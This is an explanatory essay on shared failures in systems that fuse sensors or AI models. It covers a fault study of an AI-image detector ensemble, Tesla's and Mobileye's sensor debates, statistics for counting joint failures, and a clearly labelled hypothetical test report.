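Missing data can also mislead AI ensembles. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built and deployed a system that estimates whether an image is AI-generated, then tested it and published the faults they found in *Fusion Under Component Failure*. Three detectors made by others supply five scores from 0 for "real" to 1 for "AI-generated". One detector, AIDE, supplies three of the scores from versions trained on different images. A trained combiner of 100 small decision trees turns the five scores into one probability.

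They first compared ways of combining the scores on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them real. An image counted as AI-generated if its final score was above 0.5:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single detector, a version of AIDE | 94.70% |
| Maximum of the five scores | 71.85% |
| Average | 87.10% |
| Majority vote | 85.50% |
| Combiner as deployed | 94.70% |

The maximum rule made 563 errors, at least 551 of which were real photographs labelled as AI-generated. Singh and colleagues blame a detector called Nonescape, which wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real photographs, but at least 155 of the false alarms must have come from other detectors. A cut-off higher than 0.5 would probably have removed many false alarms, because the maximum still ranked most AI-generated images above most real ones.

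Most of the majority vote's errors were probably AI-generated images that it failed to flag. Three of the five scores were above 0.5 for only 34% to 54% of the AI-generated images, which means many of those images would not have received the three votes needed.

The system originally gave a score of 0 whenever a detector could not read an image, so a technical fault counted as a confident judgment that the image was real. Singh and colleagues replaced the zero with a marker for missing data, which sends the calculation down a default branch in each decision tree. They expected this to represent missing evidence.

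None of the detectors failed on any of the 2,080 ordinary images in the study. To see what would happen if they did, Singh and colleagues made 14 awkward files, including damaged images, unusual colour formats and a text file with an image extension. The system handled most of these properly and returned an error for files it could not read at all. Two oddly shaped images exposed a serious fault:

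| Image size in pixels | Scores missing | Remaining scores | Fused probability of "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.019 | 0.9985 |
| 4096 × 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 0.9991 |

All the detectors that had not failed indicated that the images were real, but the combiner put the probability that they were AI-generated at almost 100%. A single pixel does not contain enough information to judge either way, so the system should have given no verdict. It attached a warning that some detectors had failed, but still returned the probability.

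This happened because the combiner's training data included no missing scores. Training therefore never set the default branches to handle them, and nearly all of those branches happened to point towards "AI-generated". When Singh and colleagues marked all five scores as missing, the combiner returned 0.9995, compared with 0.0006 when all five scores were zero. Half of the test images were AI-generated, so a combiner with no evidence should have returned about 0.5.

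### Why the scores disappeared together

The three AIDE scores were missing in both cases because all versions of AIDE select small patches from an image in the same way, and this step fails on images with extreme shapes. Earlier, a software fault on Apple computers had disabled all three for every image. The system then presented verdicts based on two detectors as if all the scores had been available. One document received a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another.

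Tests that remove scores at random can easily miss this problem. If three scores are each missing for 10% of images, all three are missing for 1 in 1,000 images when they fail independently, but for 1 in 10 when they always fail together.

Singh and colleagues also tested removing scores at random. With half of the scores missing, the accuracy of a combiner trained on complete data fell from 98% to 73%. Replacing each missing score with that detector's average kept accuracy at 84%. Retraining the combiner on data with missing scores raised accuracy to about 90%, however the missing scores were marked. But developers can train only for the failures they think of, so Singh and colleagues recommend handling faults with a fixed rule outside the trained combiner.

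The paper's quorum rule, which needed no retraining, requires scores from at least two different detectors before the system gives a verdict. Only Nonescape worked on the single pixel, so the system abstained. According to the paper's summary, this rule prevented both errors, but the 4096 × 3 image met the quorum because two detectors had worked. Another rule corrected that result by ignoring the combiner when scores are missing and averaging the ones that remain. The average was 0.25, in agreement with both detectors.

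A quorum has to count only components that can fail separately. If the rule had required any three scores, the three versions of AIDE could have met it by themselves, even though one fault can affect all three.

These two images show that the rules can work, but not how often the system would abstain in ordinary use. The quorum avoids a false verdict, but someone still has to decide what happens to an image without a verdict. If a website publishes it anyway, an attacker can get a fake image through by making the detectors fail. If the website blocks it, people with unusual but genuine files can't post them.

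### Was the ensemble better than its best detector?

The deployed combiner and the best single detector each made 106 errors on the 2,000 faces. The single detector missed 99 AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 7 real ones, while the combiner missed 40 and wrongly flagged 66.

Although the single detector and the combiner are equally accurate on a balanced test, which is better in practice depends on how common AI-generated images are. In a stream of 10,000 images of which 1% are AI-generated, the single detector would find about 90 of the 100 and raise 69 false alarms. The combiner would find 96 but raise about 650 false alarms.

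The combiner beat the single detector only when it had been trained on the kind of images it would judge. Singh and colleagues retrained it on face images from the test collection, each time leaving out the images used for testing, and its accuracy rose to 98.05%. The single detector reached 96.60% after they used images from the same collection to adjust its scores. They also corrected an earlier draft, which had claimed that the single detector was better because it compared the adjusted detector with a combiner trained on different data.

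Even that result is uncertain because of how the images were stored. In a sample of 250 from each group, all the real photographs used one JPEG compression setting and all the AI-generated ones used another, so software could tell the groups apart without reading the pixels. The detectors may have relied partly on traces of compression, so their accuracy could be much lower on images all compressed the same way.

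The system correctly classified about half of a separate set of 80 screenshots, which is no better than chance. Labelling every image "real" would have been correct for 62.5% of them. The sample is too small to show whether fusion reduced or worsened the decline. Screenshots also remove the original compression, which might explain some of the decline.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The combiner's original training data no longer exist, the faces came from a 2019 image generator, and neither collection properly tests performance on images from modern diffusion models. They did not test deliberate attacks, and they chose some of their analyses after seeing the data. None of this affects the finding about missing scores, which anyone can check by giving the published combiner the same inputs.

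### Which sensor should win in a car?

In April 2021, Elon Musk asked which sensor wins when radar and vision disagree. *Tesla All In for Computer Vision* reports that he considered vision much more precise, and so thought it better to improve vision than to fuse sensors. Tesla announced the next month that it would stop fitting radar to new cars. In August 2025, Musk extended the argument to lidar, saying that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention". Electrek also quotes him as saying, "We turned off radars in Teslas to increase safety."

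His question has an answer if the error rates are known. Suppose a camera and a radar have the error rates of the two detectors at the start of this section, and 1% of scenes contain an object. Out of a million scenes, only the radar raises an alarm in 475 with an object and 19,404 without one, so about 1 in 42 radar-only alarms is correct. Braking on such an alarm is worth it only if hitting an object is more than about 41 times as harmful as braking for nothing.

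Now suppose that the camera misses half of all objects at night. An alarm from the radar alone is then correct about one time in five, and braking is worthwhile if a collision is just over four times as harmful as braking needlessly. The better response depends on the conditions and on the harm each mistake would do, so neither sensor should always override the other. The car can also slow down slightly while it collects more data, instead of braking hard or carrying on.

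Removing the radar ends the disagreement but leaves the camera's errors in place. In the 475 scenes where only the radar detected an object, a camera-only car would have no sign that anything was wrong. In principle, an extra sensor can't make the best possible system less safe, because the software could always ignore it. But real software may not find the best way to use the sensor, and a poor sensor can do harm under a simple rule. If the radar raised false alarms in 10% of empty scenes, a car that braked for either sensor would brake unnecessarily in 11.8% of them, compared with 2% using the camera alone.

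Tesla's original complaint seems to have been largely about poor radar. Electrek reported in 2023 that Musk had been frustrated with the radar's quality and still thought a much sharper one would improve the system. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* says that Tesla was installing a new version of the radar two years after dropping the old one. But in his 2025 statement, Musk made no exception for better radar or lidar.

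Supporters of cameras also argue that people drive using sight alone. That suggests cameras could be enough with good enough software, but it doesn't show that current software is that good, and people also crash in fog and darkness. Cost is a more practical argument. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that cameras are cheaper than lidar and that serving the American taxi market would take millions of vehicles.

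As of 2026, Waymo holds that cameras alone are not enough for a driverless service at scale. It uses a trained network to resolve conflicts between sensors, rather than a fixed rule that favors one of them.

Mobileye also wants several types of sensor, but in two complete systems that it can validate separately. Musk's question applies to this design, because the two systems can reach opposite conclusions. If either one can make the car brake, the car will miss fewer objects but brake unnecessarily more often. If both have to agree, the reverse is true.

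The evidence does not settle the dispute. Musk argued against Waymo's sensors by claiming that its cars can't drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers. On the other side, former Tesla employees, test drivers and safety officials told reporters that crashes and near misses increased after Tesla removed the radar. These interviews don't give a crash rate or rule out other causes. Waymo's low crash rate is much stronger evidence that its cars are safe, but it reflects the whole car, not just the sensors.

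A fair comparison would change only the sensors. Waymo could replay its recorded drives through a camera-only version of its software, retrained to work without lidar or radar. Engineers could then count the dangerous objects that only lidar or radar had detected, and the times those sensors would have made the car brake unnecessarily. They would need separate counts for darkness, rain and fog, because an average over mostly clear days could hide the cases that matter most.

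Replays can't fully show how a different decision would have changed the drive, so real crash data would also help. Tesla switched off the radar in cars already on the road, so it could publish crashes per mile for the same models before and after the change, on similar roads and with the assistance system switched on. If the rate fell after allowing for other software changes, that would support Musk's claim about the old radar, but it wouldn't show whether a modern radar or a lidar would also make those cars less safe.

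## How can testing reveal a shared failure before deployment?

Crash data can show whether a car is safer with an extra sensor, but only after people have driven it. Before that, engineers can list what the components have in common, count how often they fail on the same inputs, and then cause faults on purpose to see how the combined system responds.

### Listing what the components share

According to ISO, Part 9 of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers the analysis of dependent failures. These include failures with a common cause and cascading failures, in which a fault in one component spreads to another. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist for car software, begins with shared resources. It also lists what must not happen to a safety-related message: corruption, repetition, loss, delay, a false identity or a wrong address.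 These are useful faults to inject in later tests.

Engineers can start from a harmful outcome, such as both sensors missing a pedestrian, and work backward to possible causes. They can also start from a cause, such as a voltage drop, and follow its effects forward. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* recommends doing both, because working forward from the details of a finished design may uncover failures that working backward missed.

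Aircraft engineers call this common-cause analysis. They look for redundant equipment in the same part of the aircraft, where one leak or fire could damage all of it. They also consider outside events such as bird strikes and check whether redundant systems are as independent as the safety calculations assume. In its guidance document *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells manufacturers to consider common causes, errors in the requirements and design, and foreseeable maintenance errors. The rinsing that let water into two of the A320's sensors was a foreseeable maintenance error.

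US rules also require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure. A manufacturer therefore can't use a shared part whose failure alone could bring down the aircraft, even if it calculates that the part will almost never break.

For a system that combines sensors or AI models, a basic list might look like this:

| Shared item | How it could make several components fail | How to check |
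|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage drop stops or resets them all | Interrupt one supply and record what stops |
| Clock | Software pairs data from different moments | Shift the timestamps |
| Calibration | Correct data end up in the wrong place | Change the stored sensor angles slightly |
| Preprocessing | One step rejects or distorts the same inputs for several models | Send damaged and unusual files |
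| Training data | Several models learn the same mistake | Compare their errors on rare objects |
| Supplier | One flawed chip or software library is in several components | Trace parts and code to their origin |
| Specification | Every component follows the same wrong definition | Have the people who need the system review it |

Weather also belongs on the list, but an engineer who relied only on ISO 26262 could leave it out. Part 9 of that standard does not address how well electronic systems perform when nothing is broken, and a camera and a lidar may both miss a pedestrian in fog even when neither is faulty. ISO 21448 covers hazards from sensors and software that work as designed but not well enough.

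Ghanem recommends checking AI models for six kinds of overlap: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, software tools, method of checking, and the standard used in the check. Buying models from different companies deals with only some of these.

A list can show where a joint failure is possible but not how often one will happen. IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, provides a method for converting answers to a series of questions into a beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause. The result is a reasonable starting point when there are no data, but it is a judgement about the design rather than a measurement.

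### Counting joint failures

To measure how often components fail together, testers run each one separately on the same inputs and record whether it passes or fails on each input. Ron and colleagues kept such a record for each of their 48 programs over a million inputs. Accuracy figures alone don't show how often components fail together. If a camera misses an obstacle in 200 of 10,000 scenes and a radar misses an obstacle in 150 of them, both could miss the same obstacle in as many as 150 scenes or in none.

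Nogueira and colleagues give a simple way to compare the record with independence. Suppose two components fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and O is the number that both fail. If their failures were independent and all tests were equally hard, the expected number of joint failures would be

E = F₁F₂ / T

The radar fails 150 of the 10,000 tests, or 1.5%. If its failures are independent of the camera's, it should also fail 1.5% of the 200 tests that the camera fails, so the expected number of shared failures is E = 200 × 150 / 10,000 = 3.

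The count would vary around 3 by luck. Its variance is

V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / [T²(T − 1)]

which is about 2.90 here, so the standard deviation is 1.70. The Z score is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts:

Z = (O − E) / √V

If testers observe 40 joint failures, Z = (40 − 3) / 1.70, or about 21.7. A Z score near zero is consistent with independence, and a negative score means the components tend to fail on different tests. A score above about 3 would rarely occur by chance, and a score of 21.7 practically rules chance out.

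Z measures how strong the evidence is, not how much protection is lost. With a tenth as many tests and a tenth as many failures of each kind, Z would be only 6.9, although the components would be just as correlated. The ratio O/E shows the size of the problem more clearly. Here the components fail together about 13 times as often as they would if they were independent.

The score is also unreliable when E is very small. If two components each fail 10 of 10,000 tests, E is 0.01, and a single joint failure gives a Z score of about 10. Yet the chance of at least one joint failure by luck is 1%, so the evidence is far from overwhelming. Testers should calculate the probability directly when E is this small.

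A similar ratio can be used when one AI model checks another. Ghanem divides the checker's miss rate on flaws the first model produced by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. In the earlier example, the checker missed 10% of flaws in general but 50% of those the code-writing model tended to produce, so the ratio is 5. Ghanem recommends calculating it separately for each type of flaw, since a checker may be independent of the writer on memory errors but not on access rules. The ratio also has to be measured again whenever either model changes.

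### When some inputs are harder than others

The calculation of E assumes that every test is equally hard. If some tests are harder for both components, Z rises even when the components share no parts and don't affect each other. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for programs.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 scenes are at night. The camera misses 180 obstacles at night and 20 by day, the radar misses 135 at night and 15 by day, and all 40 joint misses are at night. If the two sensors failed independently within each group, we would expect 180 × 135 / 1,000 = 24.3 joint misses at night and almost none by day. Darkness, or something that goes with it, such as rain, therefore accounts for most of the 40. The Z score for the night scenes is 3.8, so there is probably another shared cause as well.

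Splitting the tests in this way helps engineers find the cause, but it does not make the system safer. Both sensors still miss the same 4% of obstacles at night. If a car drives at night more often than the test set assumes, its joint miss rate will be higher than the overall 0.4%. A safety estimate should therefore include all joint failures, weighted by how often each condition occurs on the road.

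Differences in difficulty don't always fully explain why models fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested pairs of small image classifiers and sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation between failures was lowest in the most uncertain group, but even there it was about 0.25 to 0.45 on handwritten letters.

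### How much of the expected gain did the system achieve?

Redundancy effectiveness is the gain over the average component divided by the gain expected if the components failed independently. Nogueira and colleagues used it to score votes among programs, but it works for sensors too. The camera misses 2% of obstacles and the radar misses 1.5%, an average of 1.75%. A car that brakes when either one detects an obstacle would miss 0.03% if their failures were independent, a gain of 1.72 percentage points. It actually misses 0.4%, a gain of 1.35 points, so the effectiveness is 1.35 / 1.72, or 0.78.

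The pair's effectiveness looks good even though it misses 13 times as many obstacles as it would if its members failed independently. Effectiveness measures how much of the original failure rate was eliminated, while O/E measures how far the remaining rate is above the rate predicted under independence. O/E matters more when the remaining failures can kill someone.

Effectiveness can also make a pointless combination look successful. Suppose three independent detectors miss 1%, 10% and 10% of obstacles. A majority vote misses 1.18%, far below the detectors' average of 7%. The failures are independent, so the effectiveness is exactly 1, but the vote is worse than the best detector alone. Testers therefore need to compare every combined system with its best component. They should choose that component on one set of data and make the comparison on another, because the component that scores highest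 on a particular test may have done so by chance.

The second set should also come from a different source, because a shared weakness may not show up if every test image comes from the same city, camera or image generator. Singh and colleagues' image detector, for example, did well on faces but no better than chance on screenshots.

### Causing faults on purpose

Some shared causes, such as a failing power supply, may never occur in a set of recorded scenes. Testers have to create them, and then compare the final result with what each component returned by itself. The table gives the signs to look for:

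| Test | Sign of dominance | Sign of a common cause | Sign of a faulty fusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each component in turn | Performance collapses without one and barely changes without another | Removing one also disables another | The result is wrong although the remaining components are right |
| Corrupt one component | The result follows the corrupted component | A component that nobody altered changes too | The system does worse than with that component removed |
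| Corrupt several together | The damage is no greater than from corrupting one of them | One realistic event makes several wrong | The result is wrong although enough components are still right |
| Delay one data stream | Delaying one stream does nearly all the damage | One clock error shifts several streams | The system merges old and new data without a warning |
| Withhold inputs in realistic groups | Losing one group stops the system from working | One fault silences the whole group | The system gives a confident answer with too little evidence |

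If testers remove the camera by replacing its image with a black picture, a trained network may fail because it has never received such a picture, not because it depends on the camera. They should also try the signal the system uses for missing data, and an image from an unrelated scene. If they pair images of pedestrians with radar data from empty roads and the result nearly always matches the images, the camera dominates.

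Comparing the effects of corrupting a component and removing it is particularly useful, because a good fusion rule should be able to ignore a component that has become useless. If the system misses 5% of obstacles without the radar but 12% with a faulty one, the fusion rule is still relying on the faulty radar.

Tests that corrupt several components together should draw the combinations from the list of shared items, because random combinations would mostly miss the components likely to fail together. For example, heavy spray can cover a camera and weaken a lidar at once, and a wrong calibration file can misplace the data from both. The same applies to missing data, so a test of Singh and colleagues' system should remove the three AIDE scores together.

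Testers should also make components return wrong values that look normal. Singh and colleagues listed eleven faults in their own system, nine of which were failures that looked like ordinary values. For example, one detector listed its two labels in the opposite order from the others, so a program that assumed the usual order would have reversed that detector's verdicts. To catch another fault, the team added a start-up check that runs the detector on a fixed input and confirms that it returns a valid number.

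Such checks matter because a broken backup may go unnoticed until the main component fails. The FAA calls this a latent failure. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which is already present but hidden 0.1% of the time. The other must then occur no more than about once in a million flight hours to keep the chance of both below one in a billion per flight hour. If the hidden failure is present 1% of the time, the other must be ten times rarer. A test that removes a component should therefore also record whether the system reports the loss.

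A system that copes with every random disturbance may still fail against an attack designed for it, as adaptive tests of image classifiers have shown. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends having a team act as the attacker and testing defences against new kinds of attack as well as known ones.

### What a fusion benchmark can leave out

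*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, the recent study described earlier, tested sensor fusion with eight disturbances of the camera and three of the radar. It did not test an early-fusion system, because the researchers could not get the code for one. The tests showed that the camera dominated, but they could not reveal a common cause of failure because each disturbance affected only one sensor. The study also excludes simultaneous attacks on both sensors, attacks on the communication links or fusion software, and attacks on lidar. A system could therefore do well on all eleven disturbances and still fail when a clock error or a burst of spray affects both sensors.

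The disturbances also aimed to reduce performance in general, not to hide a particular pedestrian as a real attacker might.

The National Academies found that research on attacks relied on benchmark datasets that are inadequate for simulating attacks in real operations. They also found that many published attacks assume unrestricted access to the model, which an attacker is unlikely to have when ordinary computer security works. A benchmark can therefore understate some risks and overstate others, and a single robustness score does not show which.

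### How many tests are enough?

Finding a shared failure may take only a few tests, but showing that one is very rare takes an enormous number. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a run without failures is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

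p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

The trials have to be separate and take place in realistic conditions. A thousand video frames of the same parked lorry are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that the usual calculation for test drives assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. If failures cluster, for example on snowy days, a long test may provide much less information than you would expect from its mileage.

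If a camera and a radar fail independently, and each fails less than once in 1,000 trials, they fail together less than once in a million. Showing each limit with 95% confidence takes 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in total. Because either limit could be wrong, Gottschalk and colleagues test each component to 97.5% confidence, which raises the total to about 7,400. Testing the joint rate directly would take three million trials, about 400 times as many.

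But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose both components pass the same 3,700 trials. Without assuming independence, the tests show only that the components fail together less than about once in 1,200 trials. The remaining factor of about 800 in the claimed safety comes from the assumption.

Even a weak correlation can greatly raise the joint failure rate. By the earlier formula, this rate is about p² + ρp, where ρ is the correlation between the failures. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, it is 11 in a million, compared with one in a million for independent failures. To keep the joint rate below two in a million, ρ must be no more than 0.001.

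Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing a correlation is that small would take about 2.7 million trials even if the true correlation were zero, nearly as many as testing the joint rate directly. There is no easy way to avoid collecting this much data, because evidence about rare joint failures has to come from situations in which they could have occurred.

Checking the radar only when the camera fails doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. To show that the radar fails in fewer than one in 1,000 camera failures, testers need about 3,000 camera failures in which the radar works. If the camera fails once per 1,000 trials, collecting those takes about three million trials. Testers could find failures faster by driving in fog or at night, but they would then have to estimate how common those conditions are, and they could miss failures with other causes.

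Testing directly for the most serious accidents would take an impractical amount of data. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's AI perception meets a standard for fatal accidents stricter than human drivers' record. Their most favourable estimate was 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With two independent subsystems, the number would fall to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion. Several of the inputs are rough assumptions, and automatic labelling could make each image much cheaper, but neither changes the effect of correlation.

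### Can a company test each channel separately?

Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues for testing sensing subsystems separately because testing the combined system would take too much driving. The paper aims for less than one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, which the paper compares to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

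It proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It does not require them to be perfectly independent. Instead, it assumes that for any two of them

P(both fail) ≤ cp²

where c is a constant that allows for some correlation. A vote fails if any of the three pairs fails, and it can fail by missing a danger or by reporting one that doesn't exist. The total probability of a serious mistake is therefore at most 6cp². If c = 1 and p is one in 100,000, this is 0.6 in a billion, so each subsystem needs in the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

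The constant c makes the argument stronger than simply multiplying the subsystems' failure rates. It means the same as O/E, which was about 13 for the camera and radar in the earlier example. With c = 13, each subsystem would have to fail less than about once in 280,000 examples, and showing that would take roughly 840,000 examples without a failure. This is several times more testing, but still far less than a billion examples.

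A value of c measured on common failures may not apply to rare ones. The formula for correlated failures gives c = 1 + ρ/p. If ρ is 0.01, c is only 2 when each component fails once in 100 trials, but about 1,000 when each fails once in 100,000. For c to stay small as the components improve, the correlation has to fall along with the failure rate. That happens if engineers remove shared faults as quickly as separate ones. Littlewood doubted that they do when he discussed the beta factor.

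*On a Formal Model* defends the assumption with examples. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but supposedly it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar detect false ones in the reflections from droplets. The vote counts these two kinds of mistake separately, so they would not add up to a majority. The affected subsystem would also make the car drive slowly in heavy fog, so a needless emergency stop would do little harm.

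These are plausible reasons to expect a low correlation, but they aren't measurements. Fog can also weaken the lidar's reflections, so that the lidar misses the same pedestrian as the camera. Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that lidar and radar would fail as independently as Mobileye assumed. MacSurfer quotes him saying that "someone will have to demonstrate" that the assumptions are true.

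Mobileye's current two-channel design avoids part of that objection, because lidar and radar are in the same channel and no longer have to be independent of each other. Mobileye says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it, and that it can validate each channel against a much less demanding target.

The 3/n rule gives a saving close to the one Mobileye promises. Showing that one channel fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. Showing directly that the pair fails no more than once in 100 million hours would take about 300 million failure-free hours.

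The main objection to this kind of argument is Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation that proving the correlation is low enough would use up the saving. Their experiments also suggest that AI components are unlikely to fail independently by default. Two small networks trained on the same handwritten letters had a failure correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images reduced it to 0.58, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. For photographs, the correlation fell from about 0.73 to 0.65.

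Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, a simple substitute for different sensors, reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the expected saving in test data. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. The networks were tiny and made far more mistakes than a car could tolerate, and two views of a digit differ much less than a camera image and a radar signal. The experiments therefore don't show how strongly Mobileye's channels are correlated, only that separate data and designs are not enough to establish independence.

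Testing each channel separately is still useful because it shows which one made a mistake, and engineers can fix a channel that fails too often on its own before anyone studies the combination. Mobileye can also test camera software on recordings from billions of miles of customers' driving. But only a vehicle with both channels can record a joint failure, so a claim about the pair needs data from such vehicles as well as physical reasons to expect the channels to fail differently. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the amount of test driving and found that every one had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

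### A short test report

The following report is for a hypothetical camera-radar system that brakes a car for obstacles. All the figures are invented and continue the earlier example.

The camera and radar share a power supply, clock and calibration file. The same supplier labelled the training data for both. The specification defines an obstacle as anything more than 30 centimetres high, so neither detector has learned to report a person lying flat.

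The test set has 10,000 scenes with an obstacle, each from a different drive, and 10,000 without one. The camera misses 200 obstacles, the radar misses 150, and both miss the same 40, all at night. If the misses were independent, we would expect only 3 joint misses, so Z is 21.7. Allowing for chance, the true rate of joint misses is probably between 0.29% and 0.54%.

The fused system misses 190 obstacles, more than the radar alone does. It misses the 40 that neither sensor detects, 140 of the 160 that only the radar detects, and 10 of the 110 that only the camera detects. Its redundancy effectiveness is −0.09. The fusion rule therefore causes most of the misses, because it usually discards a radar detection unless the camera confirms it.

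The rule does reduce false alarms. The radar alone raises 300 in the empty scenes, while the fused system raises 50. Braking hard for every radar detection would remove most of the misses but cause several times as many false alarms.

**Fault tests.** Each test uses the same 10,000 scenes with an obstacle:

| Fault | Obstacles missed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | Worse than the radar alone |
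| Camera removed | 8,200 | The camera dominates, since the radar alone misses only 150 |
| Radar removed | 205 | The radar contributes very little |
| Camera blurred | 3,100 | Correct radar data do not correct the camera |
| Radar distances wrong | 230 | The radar has little influence, so its errors do little harm |
| Spray on both sensors | 1,400 | Common cause: both sensors miss the same 450 obstacles, against 90 expected |
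| Radar data 0.3 seconds late | 260 | The system gives no warning that the data don't match |
| Shared power interrupted | 10,000 | Common cause and faulty rule: the system reports a clear road |

The second dataset contains 2,000 scenes from a snowy city, each with an obstacle. The camera misses the obstacle in 160 scenes and the radar misses it in 50. Both miss it in 30 scenes, compared with 4 expected if their failures were independent. The fused system misses it in 155, about three times as many as the radar alone.

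The radar is not a backup for the camera, and the system is not ready for use. The engineers should give the sensors separate power supplies, make the system report missing or late data, and have the car slow down when only the radar detects something. They also need to correct the definition of an obstacle and collect scenes with people lying on the road, because the current test set would not reveal a failure to detect them. They should then repeat every test on new scenes. If the repaired system has no joint misses in another 10,000 scenes, the engineers can conclude only that the joint-miss rate is below about 3 in 10,000 in the conditions they tested.
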